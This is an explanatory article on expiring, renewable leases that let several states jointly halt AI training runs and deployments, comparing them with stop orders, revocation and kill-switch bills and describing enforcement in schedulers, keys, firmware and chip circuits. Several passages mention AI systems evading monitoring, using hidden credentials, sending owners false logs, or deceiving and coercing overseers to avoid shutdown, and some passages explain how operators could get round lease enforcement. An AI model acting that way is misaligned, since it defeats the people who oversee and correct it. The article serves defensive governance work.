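# Expiring authorizations and renewable leases for AI training runs and deployments

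## What an expiring authorization is and why an approved run needs one

An expiring authorization, or lease, is permission to run an AI training job or serve a finished model. It ends at a stated time, or after a stated amount of computing, unless those who granted it renew it. The idea belongs to compute governance, the study of how to control advanced AI through the specialised chips it runs on. A lease is most useful when several parties, especially states, share an AI project and do not fully trust whoever operates the machines. If too few of them renew the lease, the work stops without anyone having to persuade the operator to obey an order.

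A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which a training run gradually adjusts until the model performs well. The run takes weeks or months on a cluster of accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic involved. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) put a typical frontier cluster at more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. To deploy the trained model, the operator copies the weights onto servers, which answer requests for as long as they stay switched on.

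*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a plan for political control of a US programme. A board, given legal authority by Congress, could approve or forbid the training of each new model. There would be formal reviews between stages, and either technical staff or leadership could call an emergency pause. A project shared by several states has no common legislature to grant such authority, and its computers are located in a member's territory, so proposals for joint control tend to rely on cryptography.

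The usual tool is a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs the digital signatures of any k of the n members. One way to build it is threshold signing, in which the members hold shares of a single private key and any k of them can produce a valid signature without anyone assembling the whole key. Commercial custody services for digital assets already work this way, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Sastry and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested a similar arrangement for risky training runs, with digital votes and vetoes distributing control over a metaphorical "start switch". Such a switch controls only whether a run starts.

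### Why start-up keys do not stop a run

Suppose five states share a project and require four signatures for any large training run. The engineers specify the code, data, number of accelerators and initial weights for a 90-day job. Experts from the member states inspect the specification, and four governments sign it. Three things then happen in the data centre.

1. The control software checks the four signatures against the job. Accelerators can make a similar check themselves: the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security controls for AI developers, has them verify that code carries a cryptographic signature before they execute it.
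2. If the project stores its weights in encrypted form, a key service releases the decryption key. The accelerators decrypt the weights into their own memory, since ordinary training arithmetic works only on the plain numbers.
3. Training begins. The accelerators read a batch of data, compute how the weights should change, change them and go on to the next batch, many thousands of times over.

The third step doesn't depend on a signature or on a member's key. If a government changes its mind on day 40, it can delete its key share and refuse to sign the next run, but the accelerators will still move on to the next batch of the current one.

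Breakdowns do not restore the members' control either. Machines fail often on a cluster this large, and the operator then reloads a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state, and continues from there. The approval needs to cover these restarts, because otherwise the engineers would have to go back to five capitals every time a part broke. But an approval that covers them is still valid on day 40, and the members can then halt the run only with a stop order, which works only if it arrives and the operator obeys it.

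This matters more because the members do not know on day 1 everything they need to know. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new capabilities can surprise a model's own developers, and that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control even before its training is complete, for example by manipulating its overseers. The leading companies' safety frameworks reflect the same worry. As of September 2025, by her account, OpenAI's called for fresh evaluations at every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The members of a joint project receive this kind of evidence after they have signed, along with political news, such as a report that the host state has been copying the weights.

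### The same run under a lease

The same four signatures could instead authorize only the first 24 hours. This period is the lease's term, which is how long the lease lasts from its latest renewal. Every eight hours, the project's software collects signatures again and sends the cluster a heartbeat, a signed message that renews the lease. This renewal interval is always shorter than the term, so that one late message does not end the run. A component in or near the cluster checks a clock and cuts the job off when the lease expires. The component may be a piece of software, a service that holds encryption keys or a circuit on the chip.

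The 08:00 heartbeat on day 40 has four signatures, so the lease is extended to 08:00 on day 41. At 10:00 two governments withdraw their consent and stop signing. The 16:00 and midnight heartbeats each get only three signatures and fail. Training continues under the last valid renewal until it expires at 08:00 on day 41, and then the run halts.

Computation ends 22 hours after the members withdraw consent, a gap called the halting delay. If the term is T and the members withdraw t hours after the last successful renewal, the delay is T − t, plus the time the machines need to shut down. Since t lies between zero and the renewal interval R, the delay falls between T − R and T, here between 16 and 24 hours. Start-up keys alone act as a lease that lasts the whole job, so with an operator who wanted to finish, the delay would have been the rest of the run, about 50 days.

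The two governments did not need a majority to block renewal. Under a k-of-n rule, any n − k + 1 members form a blocking group, which can prevent renewal by withholding signatures. When four of five members must sign, two are enough to block.

A lease can lose its protection if renewals accumulate, so each heartbeat has to reset the end of the lease to 24 hours from now. If each one instead added 24 hours to the time remaining, three heartbeats a day would add permission faster than the run could use it. By day 40 the operator would hold nearly 80 days of permission, more than enough to finish the run. The same thing would happen if officials signed many renewals in advance to save themselves work.

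A run that needs only a start-up signature continues if a member does nothing, whereas under a lease a member's inaction helps to end it. This gives the lease its strength but also its main drawback, accidental expiry, in which a lease runs out although enough members still consent. For example, the cluster cannot distinguish two signing offices that have lost their connection for a day from two governments that have withdrawn their consent.

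The case for expiring authorizations is stronger for deployments than for training runs, which eventually finish. Servers with the weights in memory can answer requests for years, so a single approval at launch amounts to a lease with no end. The same heartbeat can control these servers, but not a copy of the weights that someone has taken elsewhere.

### From file caches to chip licences

In *Leases*, the computer scientists Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases for networks in which each workstation keeps local copies of files from a central server. The server must not change a file while a workstation still relies on the old copy, and a crashed workstation cannot tell the server whether it does. A lease is a contract that gives its holder specified rights for a limited period. In their example, a workstation obtains a ten-second lease on a program file. If someone installs a new version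 during that time, the server asks the workstation for approval, and if it cannot reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to expire.

An AI authorization can likewise lapse without any message reaching its holder. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee covers crashes and lost messages, but it holds only if the workstation stops using its copy when the lease ends. That guarantee does not carry over to AI, because an operator who wants to finish a training run may have good reason to ignore the clock or set it back.

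The chip-licensing proposals of 2024 are designed for that kind of dishonest holder. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed an "operating license" for data-centre AI chips, a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module on the chip would stop it from operating without an up-to-date licence. The licence was mainly meant to enforce export controls, for example when a chip's owner turns out to have acquired it illegally, but it could later help enforce international agreements. The report estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

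In the same year, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed offline licensing. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the scheme, a licence unlocks a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or clock cycles, and a meter on the chip counts it down. When this allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. A lease can therefore end after a set amount of computing as well as on a set date. For the members of a joint project, an allowance caps how much computing the operator can still do after consent ends, but the operator can make it last longer by running the cluster slowly.

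Both proposals assume a single issuer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) instead combines an expiring licence with shared control. Its design, flexHEG, seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can enforce rules on the chip. One such rule would require a time-limited licence for very large training runs, which the issuer could in effect revoke by declining to renew it. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable remote off-switch, because a chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block any signal to stop. They add that the rules could require signatures from all, or a majority, of a set of governments. Together, these two provisions would create the lease described in the five-state example, but the report covers them in only a few sentences of an appendix, and it describes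 the mechanisms there as rough sketches.

### How far the idea has got

The technology for a shared lease is not very far along, judging by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). This April survey rates twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale. From lowest to highest, the ratings are "speculative", for concepts without a clear path to implementation; "requires R&D", for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes; "near-term", for mechanisms that need engineering but no basic research; and "currently deployable". The ratings for the mechanisms closest to a shared lease are as follows.

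| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | Speculative |
| An authority periodically renews a certificate held on the chip | Near-term on existing commercial security hardware; requires R&D to withstand hostile states |
| An off-switch built into the chip, which needs periodic authorization | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling when a licence lapses | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
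| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable as reporting to a regulator; requires R&D where hardware enforces it |

Ansari writes of multiparty control that "No prototype exists". Two years earlier, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had similarly described shared control of a model through trusted execution environments as still hypothetical. These environments are sealed areas of a chip that protect code and data even from the machine's owner.

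The twenty ratings also don't cover a licence that several states must keep renewing together. Ansari's multiparty entry concerns the start of a run, and the entries on renewal concern licences from an authority. A lease that combines multiparty approval with renewal can hardly be more mature than the less mature of the two. Ansari lists what should happen when a signatory does not respond as an open question. A silent signatory at the start of a run only delays it, but under a lease the same silence can halt a cluster of 100,000 accelerators mid-run, which makes the question central to the design.

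Proposals for international agreements show a similar split. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four would have an authority approve training runs beforehand, and three include offline licensing of chips, but only one, by Harack and colleagues, has both. The other three that require prior approval list kill-switches instead of offline licensing.

There appears to be no later prototype for training runs as of early December 2026. The nearest work concerns AI agents, deployed systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent whose stakeholders decide in each period whether it may continue, through a signed compute licence that expires when the period ends. The model excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, the kind that states in a joint frontier project would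 worry about most. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports running software. In its benchmarks, recalculating an agent's authority after a relevant change took 3.6 microseconds on average. The local decision can therefore be very fast, but this figure doesn't include the time needed to gather signatures from several governments or halt a large cluster.

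*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion survey published in September, covers twenty mechanisms for governing deployed models. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, a far better record than for training hardware. That readiness depends on a cooperative deployer, and Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. In a joint project, the member that hosts the servers may be such a state.

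## Choosing between a stop order, revocation and expiry

Members who want to end a run they have approved can order the operator to stop, revoke the authorization before it ends, or let it expire. A stop order works only if it reaches the operator and the operator obeys it. Revocation works only if the component that checks the authorization learns of the cancellation. Expiry needs no message, but the component that enforces it must have an accurate clock or count.

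In the earlier example, two governments withdraw their consent at 10:00 on day 40, 22 hours before the lease expires. If the rules let them use any of the three methods, they could issue a stop order, and a cooperative operator who received it could save a checkpoint and halt within minutes. They could also revoke the authorization, which would end the run by about 11:00 if the cluster's control software downloads a list of cancelled authorizations every hour. But if the operator has disconnected the cluster from the outside world, the stop order would not arrive and the software could not download the new list. The run would then continue until the lease expires at 08:00 the next day.

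A designer could fix revocation by making the software halt whenever it cannot fetch a fresh revocation list. The run would then need a steady supply of recent, signed statements that its authorization is still valid, so the scheme would effectively be a lease, with the list serving as the heartbeat.

| | Stop order | Revocation | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The command arrives and the operator obeys | The checking component learns of the cancellation | Too few members renew, and the component keeps correct time or count |
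| Halting delay, before shutdown time | Minutes with a willing operator, no limit with an unwilling one | At most the gap between checks, but no limit if someone blocks them | Between T − R and T |
| If contact is lost | The run continues | The run continues, unless the component insists on fresh information | The run halts, even if every member still consents |
| Typical mistake | An official acts on a false alarm, or someone forges an order | Someone cancels a valid authorization | Signing offices go offline or miss a deadline |
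| Repair | Withdraw the order | Sign a new authorization | Sign a late renewal |

A mistaken halt wastes about the same amount of machine time whichever method causes it. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $200,000 an hour, and the run also loses any progress since its last checkpoint. The methods differ more in how often they cause mistaken halts. Someone has to issue a bad stop order, whereas an authorization can expire by accident because nobody renewed it. Expiry therefore causes more mistaken halts in exchange for being more reliable against a hostile operator.

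### Why browsers missed revocations

Web security has used both revocation and expiry on a very large scale. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site sends a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, unless browsers learn that the authority has revoked it.

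Authorities published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download, and later also answered queries about single certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol. The checks slowed page loading, and the servers that answered them sometimes failed. If browsers had rejected every site for which they got no answer, much of the web would have depended on those servers, so browsers commonly loaded the page anyway. This policy, known as soft-fail, is useless against a capable thief, who usually needs some control over the victim's connection to impersonate a site and can use that control to block the query. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and announced that Chrome would stop making them by default.

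*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that about 8% of the certificates that sites were serving had been revoked. Across 30 combinations of browser and operating system, browsers often didn't check whether a certificate had been revoked, and mobile browsers never did. Chrome used a built-in list of revocations instead, but the list covered only 0.35% of them.

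The industry has since come to rely more on expiry. The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, limited certificates to 825 days from 2018, and the limit fell to 398 days in 2020. In April 2025 the forum voted for further cuts, partly because revocation was unreliable. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Under the rules, certificates that last seven days or less don't have to carry revocation information, since they will soon expire anyway.

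Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, shut down its query service in August 2025 and now relies on published lists. Its standard certificates last 90 days. In December 2025 it announced a schedule to shorten them to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days a year later. Since January 2026, any site has been able to request a certificate that lasts 160 hours. Someone who steals the key to one of these short-lived certificates has less than a week to use it, even if no browser receives notice of the theft.

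The most useful lesson for an AI lease is that revocation tends to fail when it is needed, because the party with a motive to ignore the cancellation may also control the channel that carries it. But the comparison with website certificates makes expiry look more reliable than it would be for an AI lease. Browsers enforce a certificate's end date and belong to the people whom the date protects, so a site cannot make a visitor's browser accept an expired certificate. In a joint AI project, the operator has physical possession of the machines that enforce the lease.

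Short-lived certificates also became practical only once software could renew them without human help. The software proves that the applicant still controls the web address, which a computer can check in seconds. A government's consent to a training run requires judgment, and if an office fully automates its approval, the lease will keep renewing after officials stop paying attention.

### Bombers that turned back by default

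The US Strategic Air Command faced a similar choice in the 1950s. Its bombers were vulnerable on the ground, so commanders wanted to launch them at the first warning of a Soviet attack, but that warning could be false. Under a procedure first called "fail-safe" and later "positive control", the bombers would fly to a set point outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received a coded order to proceed.

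The alternative was to send the bombers all the way to their targets unless someone recalled them. A broken radio could then have started a nuclear war. Under positive control, it would have kept one bomber out of a real war, and the Air Force accepted this loss of striking power as the lesser harm. Expiry likewise makes sense for AI where a needless halt does less harm than a run that continues against the members' will. That is often true of training, since the operator can resume from a checkpoint, but less clearly true of a deployed model that hospitals or power companies depend on.

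The comparison with the bomber procedure is limited in two ways. The crews were loyal and carried out the default themselves, so the procedure's designers did not have to plan for a pilot who wanted to continue. The crews also needed permission to proceed only once, like an operator whose training run needs signatures only at the start. A lease would require repeated permission, as if the bombers had turnaround points along the whole route.

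### Why an order to stop may fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper published by Brown University in October, examines how US authorities could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It puts the possible responses in order, with cutting electrical power last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
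|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
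| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compel companies to cut its network connections | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Officials must reach many companies and cannot miss a single path, and their legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the machines on, or the system uses computers outside the United States |

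Some of these failures have begun to appear. Colgan and colleagues report signs that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring during tests, and say that agents have acquired and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an AI system at short notice. If private firms will not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time, and they would also face unsettled legal and institutional questions. There are also practical obstacles. Officials would first have to find the building, and it might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

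These findings concern US law and deployed models, and the paper expressly leaves out international coordination. A joint training run would be easier to find, since training takes far more computing than serving a model and the members would know the site. But members outside the host state might have no way to enforce a stop order, because their own courts have no power over the site and the host's government may want the run to continue.

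According to Colgan and colleagues, officials would consider cutting the power only after the earlier responses had failed. Those responses could fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system had turned the developer's own monitoring and credentials against it, or because the people in charge did not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A capable AI system could cause any of these failures deliberately, for example by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

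A lease helps most when governments disagree, because a deadlock ends the run instead of prolonging it. An AI system that wanted to keep running would have to persuade four of the five governments to keep signing. Under a stop-order rule, it might only have to keep them from agreeing to stop it. A developer's unwillingness to stop also matters less under a lease, provided someone else controls the component that enforces it.

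A lease helps much less when nobody notices the deception, as the paper's example shows. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented servers. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, while sending its owner false logs. The model's original developer has no operational control over the agent or the servers. If the developer's licence had been a lease enforced on those servers, the developer could have stopped the agent there by declining to renew, but it would have had no reason to decline as long as the false logs were convincing.

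### The kill-switch proposals of 2026

American lawmakers took up the idea of an AI kill switch in 2026. The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

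The Secretary could give the order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill's definition includes

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down,
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage,
- a model's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and
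- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The Secretary's silence could therefore only prolong a halt that an official had already ordered. Without an order, the model would keep running, and nothing in the bill makes its authorization expire or require renewal.

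The bill backs its orders with fines of up to $20 million a day, which the Secretary could impose after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. That is a heavy penalty for a company at the bill's lower size limit of $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day. The same fine would mean little to a state that hosted a joint project. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to third parties, so it would not normally apply to a model still in training. It treats sabotage of a shutdown as an incident, but its remedy is to order the same company to attempt the shutdown again.

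As of late November, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the newly elected members took their seats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The main Senate proposal, Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (apparently S. 5417), would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. By Kennedy's account, the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that such an open-ended mandate might reach search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy's description of the bill includes nothing like periodic renewal.

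California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order two days later. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order convened experts to recommend changes to state law within two months, including a kill switch for frontier models and continued testing of the switch by an independent organisation, but it gave nobody the power to halt a model. The recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and they call for independent testing at every stage, including training. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California could add a form of expiry by making permission to run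 a model lapse whenever its kill switch had not recently passed a test, but neither the order nor the recommendations are described as doing so.

These proposals all rely on stop orders, although they differ on who may give one. A stop order can be enough when the company is willing to comply, as Anthropic was when the Commerce Department made it withdraw two models in June 2026. The closest thing to a lease in the public debate came from Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall quotes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* Nitzberg suggested a keep-alive signal for every data-centre chip: "Every minute, some message must come in." A chip that received no message from the authorities would stop operating. With a one-minute term, the authorities could halt chips very quickly, but a very short loss of contact could also halt a data centre by accident.

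Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both criticisms partly apply to the House bill. It names the official and lists the incidents, but an official would still have to judge whether, for example, a model's unexpected behaviour amounted to pursuing an unintended goal. The bill also leaves the shutdown itself to the company.

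Issuing an order takes considerable practical work. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to carry out a shutdown and may not be the model's developer. Each level also allows narrow or broad actions, so an owner at the infrastructure level, for example, could disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Whoever issues an order has to work out where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

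With a lease, the members settle most of this before the run starts. The lease names the job and the machines, and the component that will halt them is already in place. During the run, the members only have to decide whether enough of them want to continue, rather than establish that an emergency justifies stopping. This answers part of Klaassen and Frazier's objection, but it also lets a government halt the work over a trade dispute as easily as over a safety problem. When a lease expires, the entire job normally stops, whereas an official with a stop order can suspend one dangerous user and leave everyone else connected.

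### Combining a stop order with expiry

A stop order is fast but depends on the operator to obey it, while expiry is slow but does not need the operator's cooperation if the enforcement is sound. An obvious design uses both, so members who withdraw their consent send a stop order and also stop renewing.

The day-40 example gives a rough idea of the benefit of a lease. Suppose a stop order has a 10% chance of getting lost or ignored, and otherwise halts the run in 15 minutes. If the order fails, the run continues for 22 hours until the lease expires, or for 50 days until training finishes if there is no lease.

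| Method | Average halting delay | Longest halting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order alone | About 5 days | 50 days |
| Lease alone | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Both | About 2.4 hours | 22 hours |

The 10% is invented, but the pattern does not depend on it. Adding a stop order to a lease shortens the average delay and leaves the longest one unchanged. Members who fear a defiant operator should judge the design by its expiry alone, since a stop order's chance of failing against such an operator is close to 100%. That operator would also learn from the order that the lease is about to lapse, and would have up to 22 hours to copy the weights. Without the order, the operator would learn much the same thing six hours later, when the 16:00 renewal failed.

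Lease expiry can back up a stop order only if the two do not fail together. If the same software receives stop orders and counts down the lease, an operator who tampers with it, or an AI system that gains control of it, can disable both. The lease needs to be enforced by something that the recipient of the stop order cannot alter.

Issuing a stop order should also suspend that member's signature on renewals. If a ministry sends the order but its signing software goes on renewing automatically, an operator who ignores the order can carry on indefinitely. Even with the signature suspended, one government alone is not a blocking group. If the other four keep signing, the authorization won't expire, and the operator can still ignore the order.

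Revocation is still useful in this design, mainly for the signing keys. Someone who steals enough keys can renew the lease indefinitely, so the members have to cancel the stolen keys, and the cancellation has to reach the component that enforces the lease. Browsers had the same problem receiving cancellations. The remedy here is also to have the keys themselves expire after a short time, so that a thief cannot use them for long if the cancellation never arrives.

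If the members use both expiry and stop orders, a forged or hasty stop order can halt the run by mistake, as can a missed renewal. But if stop orders usually work, the members can choose a somewhat longer term, which makes accidental expiry rarer. The longer term also means a longer wait for expiry when the operator refuses to obey a stop order.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because they would lose money and their competitive position by shutting down. A lease moves that decision from the operator to the members. But the members have also paid for the run, and may find it easier to renew once more than to write off the investment.

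## Enforcing the lease in software, encryption keys or chips

A lease works only if something stops the machines when renewals stop. In a joint project, that component sits in a building the operator controls, so how hard the lease is to evade depends largely on where the designers put it. It can go in four main places. The job scheduler, the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines, can end the job. A key service can stop supplying the encryption keys that the run needs. Firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, can halt the chip, and so can dedicated circuits in the silicon.

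| Place of enforcement | What it checks | What stops at expiry | Whom the members must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | The signatures on each heartbeat, and the server's clock | The named job | The operator's system administrators |
| Key service | The same signatures, before it issues a new key | Whatever next needs a key | Whoever runs the service, and the makers of the hardware that must erase old keys |
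| Chip firmware | A signed licence made out to that chip | All work on the chip | The manufacturer, which signs the firmware |
| Dedicated circuits | A signed licence for a random number that the circuit has just produced | All work on the chip | The chip's designers and the factory that makes it |

Enforcement in the chip is harder to evade than enforcement in software, but it takes years longer to build and is less precise. A scheduler can end one job without stopping the others, whereas a chip without a licence can't run any jobs.

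### Schedulers and short-lived keys

A project could start enforcing a lease almost immediately through its job scheduler. Slurm, which many large clusters use, kills any job that passes its time limit. An engineer could give the run a 24-hour limit and write a small program that extends it whenever a heartbeat arrives with four valid signatures. But a Slurm administrator can extend the limit by hand or restart the same job under another name, so this method works only if the operator intends to comply.

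The arrangement is stronger if a separate company owns the machines. Cloud providers routinely suspend accounts and restrict access to accelerators, and Ansari rates this kind of control as deployable today. The members then have to trust the provider instead of the model's developer. A provider in the host state would still have to obey that state's government, and the method does not cover machines the developer owns.

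The members could enforce the lease by withholding encryption keys. If the project stores its weights in encrypted form, the key service could issue only short-lived keys and stop when the lease runs out. However, withholding a key has no effect until the run next needs one. During training, the accelerators hold the decrypted weights in their own memory, so training can continue after the key expires. A server that answers requests from a finished model might not need the key again for months.

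A key for checkpoints matters sooner, because the operator needs it to reload the run after a breakdown. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 accelerators, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If breakdowns rise in proportion to size, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and the run could not resume after the first one without the key. The operator can avoid this by saving an unencrypted checkpoint, since the weights in memory are already readable. To prevent that, the members need hardware that encrypts everything leaving the chip and that the operator cannot alter.

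Accelerators that train a model together exchange results at every step, so the keys for the links between them are in constant use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a protocol that could support a lease on these links. Before a job starts, a security processor attached to each accelerator requests permission from an outside authority to send data to a list of other accelerators. The authority returns the recipients' public keys and a certificate, which can carry a time limit. The processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it for each approved recipient and uses it to encrypt the data it sends.

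When the time limit passes, the processors must erase the session keys, because a chip that keeps an old key can go on using it. Each accelerator can then still calculate but cannot share its results, so a large run stalls within a step or so. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. The encryption also has to cover slower routes. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an operator could pass data between accelerators through the servers' ordinary processors.

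### A licence in the chip's firmware

RAND's proposal for offline licensing left many details open. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer might add to existing chips through an update.

The licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It contains the number of the chip it is for, the licence's own number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six and a half days on a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second.

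1. When the chip starts, it verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. The firmware looks in permanent memory for a valid, unused licence. The device number must match the chip, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, and the allowance must be a sensible amount. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
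4. If there is one, the firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

The device number stops the operator from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the licence number stops them from using it twice on the same chip. The file can reach the chip by any route, including a memory stick, so the cluster need not be online. Petrie also suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction such as two-thirds of them, in case someone steals a key. If member governments signed instead of regulators, the same rule would set the renewal threshold for a joint project.

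For this, the chip must verify its firmware, prevent the owner from restoring an older version, and have permanent memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 appears to have all three security features, but the memory may be too small for frequent renewals. The safest way to record a used licence is to burn a tiny one-time fuse, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A 90-day run that renews its licence every eight hours would need 270 licences.

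Larger licences would use fewer fuses, but each would last longer. In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a request containing random data, which the regulator signs. The chip accepts only an answer to its latest request, so it does not have to remember old licences.

Members who rely on firmware also rely on every version the manufacturer has signed. If one version has a flaw, an owner who never installs a later version can exploit it indefinitely. Nvidia had this kind of trouble in 2021, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. Within weeks of launching the first of them, it accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit.

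### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An attacker who defeats the firmware's single check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works only while it has a usage allowance.

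1. When the chip powers up, the block's allowance is zero, so the block is off.
2. The block generates a nonce, a 128-bit random number that it uses only once, and the chip sends this to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
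5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

An old licence no longer works because the block has since switched to another nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches an old one at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after tens of trillions of licences. The block holds no secret for an attacker to steal, since a public key can check signatures but cannot make them. Petrie would mix in blocks of other designs to protect against a flaw in any one method. Some of these would use no cryptography and would instead compare the licence with a long list of secret bits.

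The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. This estimate assumes that all transistors are the same size, and Petrie warns that fitting in thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

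Signing the licences may be harder than finding room for the blocks. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 accelerators, every renewal would require signatures for a billion nonces. If leases were renewed every eight hours, each signing government would have to help produce about 35,000 signatures a second. The governments could delegate this to a server, but whoever controlled the server would then control the lease. A better solution might be to combine all the nonces into one short digest for the governments to sign, and to add circuitry to each block to check that the digest includes its nonce. Petrie leaves approval by several parties to future work.

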